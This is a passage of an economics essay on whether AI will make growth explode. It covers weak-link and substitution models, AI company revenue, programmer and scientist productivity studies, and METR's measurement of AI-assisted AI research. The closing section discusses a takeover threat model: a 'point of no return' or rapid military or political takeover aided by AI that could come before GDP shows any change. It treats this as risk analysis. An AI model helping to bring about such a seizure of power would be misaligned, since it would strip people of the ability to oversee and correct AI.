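Most economists don't expect growth to jump. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey included growth figures for the twentieth century but nothing about advanced AI or the longer acceleration before 1900, so it is weak evidence of what the experts would expect if AI could do most work.

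The main economic argument that AI would raise growth slowly is that the tasks it cannot do would limit total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in a 2019 model that treats AI as the latest form of automation. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever still needs human labour, such as nursing. Overall growth then depends increasingly on work where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. The three economists also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

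Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. They set the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − a), at 0.3, which makes a, the power in the CES formula, about −2.3. A power below 0 caps the gain, however much AI produces.

The table shows how many times larger output becomes. The third row follows from the same formula.

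| Tasks that AI does without limit, by share of output's value | Power −2.3 (elasticity 0.3) | Power −1 (elasticity 0.5) | Power −0.33 (elasticity 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour, 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All labour, 67% | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| All but 5% of tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is their estimate for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. With their preferred power, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about 19%. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add less than 2 percentage points to yearly growth. With a power of −0.33, the same automation over the same period would add about 13 percentage points.

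The calculation probably understates the gain. It holds labour and equipment in the remaining tasks fixed, but people whose work AI took over could move into those tasks, and higher output would pay for more machines. But no technology makes anything in unlimited amounts, and the change might take much longer than ten years.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines in the United States have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If no further tasks had moved to machines after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

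These figures depend on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool of the share of tasks businesses had automated at different dates, a measurement the researchers themselves call heroic. If the real pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The 87% figure also falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. The general argument may well be right, but the data do not firmly establish it.

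### Slow and fast versions of the same model

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. They ran the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines continue to improve faster than people by the same margin as they have in American private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the margin has been 9.5 percentage points a year.

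With the slower rate, growth of income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. With the faster rate, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the faster scenario starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the rate the United States has had, so it describes what would happen if the whole economy behaved like the computer industry and is not a forecast from present conditions.

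The researchers also varied how automation ends. In one variant AI eventually does everything, in another 3% of tasks always need people, and in the third people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow version, the three variants give almost the same growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first variant and falls back in the second towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the researchers assume people improve. We therefore might not be able to tell from growth figures for the next few decades whether some tasks will always limit growth.

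Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but expects automation to come earlier. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what it gives as Jones's fastest scenario. That 13% is higher than the figure in the March 2026 version of Jones's paper.

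Forecasts for the near future also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. Even at the higher figure, AI would contribute about as much as computers did before 1990, which is far too little to count as a jump in growth.

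Some weak links are organisational. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) argues that slow organisational and political change could hold growth back even if AI improves quickly. On this view, even large gains from AI would arrive over a few decades, not within a year or two.

### How well can AI's output replace everything else?

Economists and AI researchers agree that growth could explode if AI did everything, and that it would not if AI did only a small part. Between those extremes, growth depends on how well AI's output substitutes for other things, because whatever it can't replace can become a bottleneck. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

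Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, divides the economy into information and "stuff", which is everything else, such as labour, energy and materials. If producers can easily substitute information for stuff, growth will rise, perhaps without limit. If they can't, even enormous improvements in computing will eventually stop mattering to the economy. In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity of substitution between information equipment and labour at 1.25 (a CES power of 0.2) and lets the equipment improve by 10% a year. Growth explodes, but only after about 70 years. The ability to replace labour is therefore not enough for rapid growth while the share of machines is small and rising slowly.

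Nordhaus tested whether this was happening in the United States. In data on consumer spending since 1929, people bought more of the goods whose prices fell quickly, but not enough to raise those goods' share of total spending. This pattern slows growth, because the fast-improving goods become a smaller part of the total. From this and other tests, Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not near.

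The same thing happened with computing. According to Jones, an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet software accounts for only about 2% of American output. If the price of AI's output falls as fast as its quantity grows, the automated part of the economy may never reach the 10% share at which Christiano expects it to add 5 percentage points to growth.

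The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's approach with twelve indicators and finds no decisive evidence of an economic transformation as of 1 July 2026. It leaves out his most direct test, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, because consistent, timely estimates are hard to get.

Past estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour may be a poor guide. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which supports the idea of weak links. But it comes from an economy in which machines could do only certain tasks and people had to do the rest. When a machine becomes able to do a new task, it becomes a direct replacement for the worker who did it, and the measured relation between capital and labour changes. The elasticity therefore indicates how much the remaining human tasks would hold back growth, but not how many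 such tasks there will be.

### Could the AI sector supply itself?

How fast AI could raise growth also depends on what it needs from the rest of the economy. A software company that uses AI still needs chips, electricity and buildings. If AI and robots could make all of these, along with more robots, their sector could keep expanding even while hospitals and schools changed slowly. The sector's output would then add to total output much as farming added to foraging.

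The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause such a rise on its own. The simulation in which automating software research and 5% of other work is enough does not rely on software research alone, because it also includes higher output funding further research and automation in other sectors. The two results therefore need not conflict.

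Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separates three feedback loops: AI improving its own software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgements about AI progress and do not translate directly into economic growth. The software loop could start soonest because it can run on existing computers, but by these estimates it is the most likely to run out of improvements. Chip production has the best chance of continuing, but it needs factories, power stations and mines, which take years to build.

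An AI sector could become large without being fully self-sufficient. Suppose it buys inputs worth 10% of its own output from the rest of the economy. When it accounts for 1% of total output, it uses only about 0.1% of what everyone else produces. That share rises to 10% when the sector reaches half of total output, and to 90% when it reaches nine-tenths. Outside supply would therefore become a general limit only late in the sector's growth.

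Some inputs could run short much sooner. A sector that buys little overall may still need most of the world's supply of some machine or material, so it can grow only as fast as those suppliers expand. Permits and grid connections could also limit its growth. Explosive growth would also require building more than three times as fast as Japan did in its boom years, probably with robots doing much of the construction.

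One of the Stanford indicators measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up, across the whole supply chain, as income for owners of capital instead of workers. If machines could make more machines without people, the share would be 100%. In the July 2026 figures, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, with no sign that electronics production was becoming independent of human labour.

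This indicator could still miss the start of such a change, because a few fast-growing, highly automated factories would hardly affect the industry average at first. The share also depends on wages and profits, so it can change even when the division of work between people and machines stays the same.

### Which earlier change would AI resemble?

Davidson's argument for explosive growth relies partly on the acceleration before 1880, although the evidence for acceleration before 1500 is weak. It also relies on models that economists designed to explain steady twentieth-century growth, which tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour. AI could also expand faster than populations did, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while a copy of an AI system needs only hardware to run on. But companies will build more AI systems only as long as they expect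 the systems' work to earn more than it costs.

An AI sector that supplied itself would resemble farming more than early factories. Farmers grew their own food, saved seed and raised children, so they could multiply without help from foragers. Today's AI companies are more like the early factories, which depended on farms for food, fodder and workers. The parallel with farming would begin to hold only when machines could build and power more machines.

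Coal eased the limit that land placed on growth, somewhat as AI might ease the limit set by labour, but British growth still peaked at little more than 2% a year. Other limits remained, including the supply of workers, who could not be manufactured. If AI removed that limit too, growth could rise much further, until energy, materials or construction limited it.

Those who expect growth to rise slowly point to steam, electricity and computers, none of which caused a lasting increase in the growth of income per person in the leading economy. Jones adds that some of these technologies automated parts of research, with no visible effect on long-run growth. This is a strong precedent for AI that helps people with their work, since people would still have to do whatever it could not, but a much weaker one for AI that can do nearly everything, because the earlier technologies always left people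 with essential tasks.

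## What growth figures show about AI so far

In 2026 AI was growing extremely fast but was still a very small part of the world economy, so national growth figures can't yet show much about its effect. The size of the AI industry and studies of the people who use AI most provide better evidence.

### Revenue and computing power

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist AI companies. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent rate. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Growth may be slowing, because revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but the next doubling took about four months.

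These figures are approximate. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI warns that individual figures in its *AI companies* database, which draws on company statements and press reports, are not completely reliable.

You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI's total revenue is almost $200 billion a year, which they call about a thousandth of the world economy. It is closer to one six-hundredth (0.17%) of gross world product, which was $118 trillion in 2025. Revenue is also only a rough measure of output. Some of it pays for chips and electricity that other companies produced, while customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it.

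Spending on computing power is growing at a similar pace. Anthropic's spending is increasing about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026.

If AI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026 and all of it counted as extra output, simple addition implies that AI added about 0.1 percentage points to world growth. Even if all of that output were American, it would have added only about 0.4 points to US growth, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output.

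The table shows what would happen if AI revenue kept tripling from $200 billion while everything else grew by 3% a year, with no change in prices.

| Years after August 2026 | AI revenue | Share of world output | World growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 trillion | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | $1.8 trillion | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | $5.4 trillion | 4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | $16 trillion | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | $49 trillion | 26% | 24% |

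AI would therefore be hard to see in world growth until about 2028 but obvious by 2030. You and Bye make a similar projection but do not consider it a reasonable forecast, because companies' growth normally slows as they get larger. They use it to show that within about six years, either growth in AI revenue will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

The exact growth rate matters for Christiano's test of takeoff speed. An AI sector that tripled every year until it dominated the economy would produce a slow takeoff, but the threshold for a fast one is about 3.2-fold growth a year. The two companies' revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025.

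### Building AI and producing with it

AI also raises output because companies are buying chips and building data centres. These count towards output as they are produced, even if nobody ever finds a good use for them.

American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, which Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew at a rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. (An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A rate of 37.4% means that spending rose by about 8% within the quarter.)

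Much of the equipment came from abroad, so it added less to American output than these figures suggest. If such equipment made up 2% of a country's output, growth of 37% would add about 0.7 percentage points to the country's growth. But if the country imported 70% of the equipment, only about 0.2 points would remain, because the rest is the output of the countries that made it. The economist James Hamilton made this point in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 29 October 2026), calling AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment boom suggests. World output includes all of the equipment, wherever it was made.

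AI investment may also displace other investment. Spending on housing fell at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes this to data centres displacing home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, some AI investment replaced other output instead of adding to it.

A building boom raises growth only while spending is rising. If data centre investment goes from 1% to 2% of output in a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth that year, but it adds nothing further if it then stays at 2%. So unless people produce more with the finished data centres, the boom raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

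### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (25 November 2026). The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and has averaged 3.1% since 1947, so the latest figure is high but not unusual for a single quarter.

Quarterly growth varies far too much to reveal an effect as small as AI's probably is. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. A revision also raised the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. That 0.9-point change is larger than the 0.7 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add.

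World growth also looks ordinary. The International Monetary Fund's July forecast of 3.0% for 2026 shows no sign of acceleration, as we would expect if AI added about 0.1 percentage points.

Productivity has improved more clearly. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December. In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, although the first estimate was 3.6%.

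| Period | Yearly growth of US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% |

Growth has returned to its long-run average after a weak decade, but is still below the 2.8% reached during the computer surge of 1995 to 2004. AI can't explain the whole improvement, because the latest period starts three years before ChatGPT appeared. That period also includes the pandemic, when many low-productivity businesses closed and reopened.

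The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share would fall if AI moved work from people to machines, but it also falls when companies raise profit margins for other reasons. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the year, so any gains from AI so far are more likely to have come from offices than from factories.

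Even if the productivity J-curve is hiding some of AI's effects, none of these figures resembles the early stage of economy-wide explosive growth.

### More code, few more products

Some of the best evidence on bottlenecks comes from programmers, who adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to keep people who were privately using AI out of the comparison group.

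The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of work | After adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes proposed for a project (pull requests) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published versions (releases) | 1.3 |

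The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort (a CES power of −3), close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, total output would rise by only 26% if AI did half of the work by value in unlimited amounts.

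In most of the four large app stores studied, the number of new apps rose after mid-2025. But people did not use new apps more in the first three months after launch, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people take time to discover the good ones.

Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release can now contain more improvements. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. The estimate describes how people worked soon after they adopted the tools, before they had much time to remove the bottlenecks.

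*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose head of technology told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of changes per developer that the firm accepted into its code had almost doubled, and the share of changes that developers later reversed had not risen.

Splitting work into smaller pieces does not explain the gain, since code changes became larger, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience. After allowing for firm-wide changes, He and colleagues associate AI with output about 1.5 times as high. A typical company may gain less, because this firm was keen on AI and did not limit its use. AI hardly helped with older parts of the code.

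This is compatible with the evidence for bottlenecks, because accepted changes are an intermediate product, and Demirer and colleagues also found large gains at that stage. The firm's reviewers each had to handle twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that were later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that the lighter human review did little immediate damage. However, that figure would not reveal code that was harmless but useless, or problems that appear years later.

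Review limited the firm's output only as long as people had to do it carefully. That bottleneck weakened once managers accepted automated review, because AI could then take over part of the work. Growth depends more on whether AI can also take over the later stages, such as choosing what customers need, than on another tenfold increase in lines of code.

### Scientists' untested ideas

Science has a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, this would allow about 18% more work.

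About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Generating ideas and analysing data have become easier, but someone still has to grow the cells or run the trial. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers and engineers discuss what they expect AI agents to do next. The introduction calls checking AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for science policy.

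AI may still help scientists even if it adds to a list of ideas they have not tested. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may make more discoveries by choosing the best ten from a thousand than from twenty, but only if scientists or AI can tell which ideas are promising. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, which can be wrong. Google, which sells AI, took part in the research.

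### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research has fewer physical bottlenecks than biology, because researchers can run many of their experiments on computers. It is also where a feedback loop would begin. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether one had begun at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November, and Lorica (2026) summarises them in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

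According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

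The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve faster than at less well-defined work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of their reasoning.

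Doubled speed is strong evidence that AI helps with AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. AI tools might make researchers twice as fast once, after which progress would continue at the new pace, or they might create a self-reinforcing loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Comparing two periods can't distinguish these possibilities. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz concludes that simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the loop is already self-reinforcing.

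OpenAI's measurements show that its AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one did not affect the other, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time.

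Agents save time even when they complete only part of a task, because people can finish the rest. But the work left to people limits the gain. In an earlier post from September with the same main title, OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write.

Faster AI research may have little immediate effect on economic output, partly because the AI industry is still tiny. National accounts also generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs, so if the same researchers with the same equipment make twice as much progress, measured output stays the same. A better model adds to output only after the company releases it and customers learn to use it. The firm that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its accepted code.

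### Would GDP give a warning?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, is a poor and late signal of how far AI has come. He thinks the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before economic growth speeds up.

One reason is that transforming an economy may take longer, and require cheaper AI, than gaining political power. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a government or political movement might be willing to pay for it. Companies need years to build factories and adopt new products, while a military or political takeover could be quicker. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves, so it would add little to ordinary production.

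Kokotajlo also points to European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. Someone who watched only world output would not have noticed the change until long after Europe's dominance had become hard to reverse.

The best reply to the historical argument is that world output is the wrong measure. A commenter pointed out that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820, so growth in a leading country had risen well before 1850. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries' output is a better measure than the world's, and accepted that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought.

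The reply is not conclusive. Part of Britain's growth after 1500 was recovery from the plague. Spain conquered much of the Americas, but its population growth rose only from 0.11% a year before 1500 to 0.13% in the next two centuries, so its conquests would have been hard to foresee from its growth figures.

GDP is still the right measure of whether AI makes the economy grow faster, but it shows the change late. For earlier signs, Kokotajlo prefers the share prices of AI companies, though he doesn't think they are a great measure. Revenue has an advantage over share prices because it measures what customers already pay, not what investors hope for. In the projection above, AI revenue would triple twice before world growth reached 4%.

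But AI that a company or government kept for its own use would not show up in revenue. To detect it, outsiders would need measurements from inside the organisation, like METR's at Anthropic, and permission to publish them.
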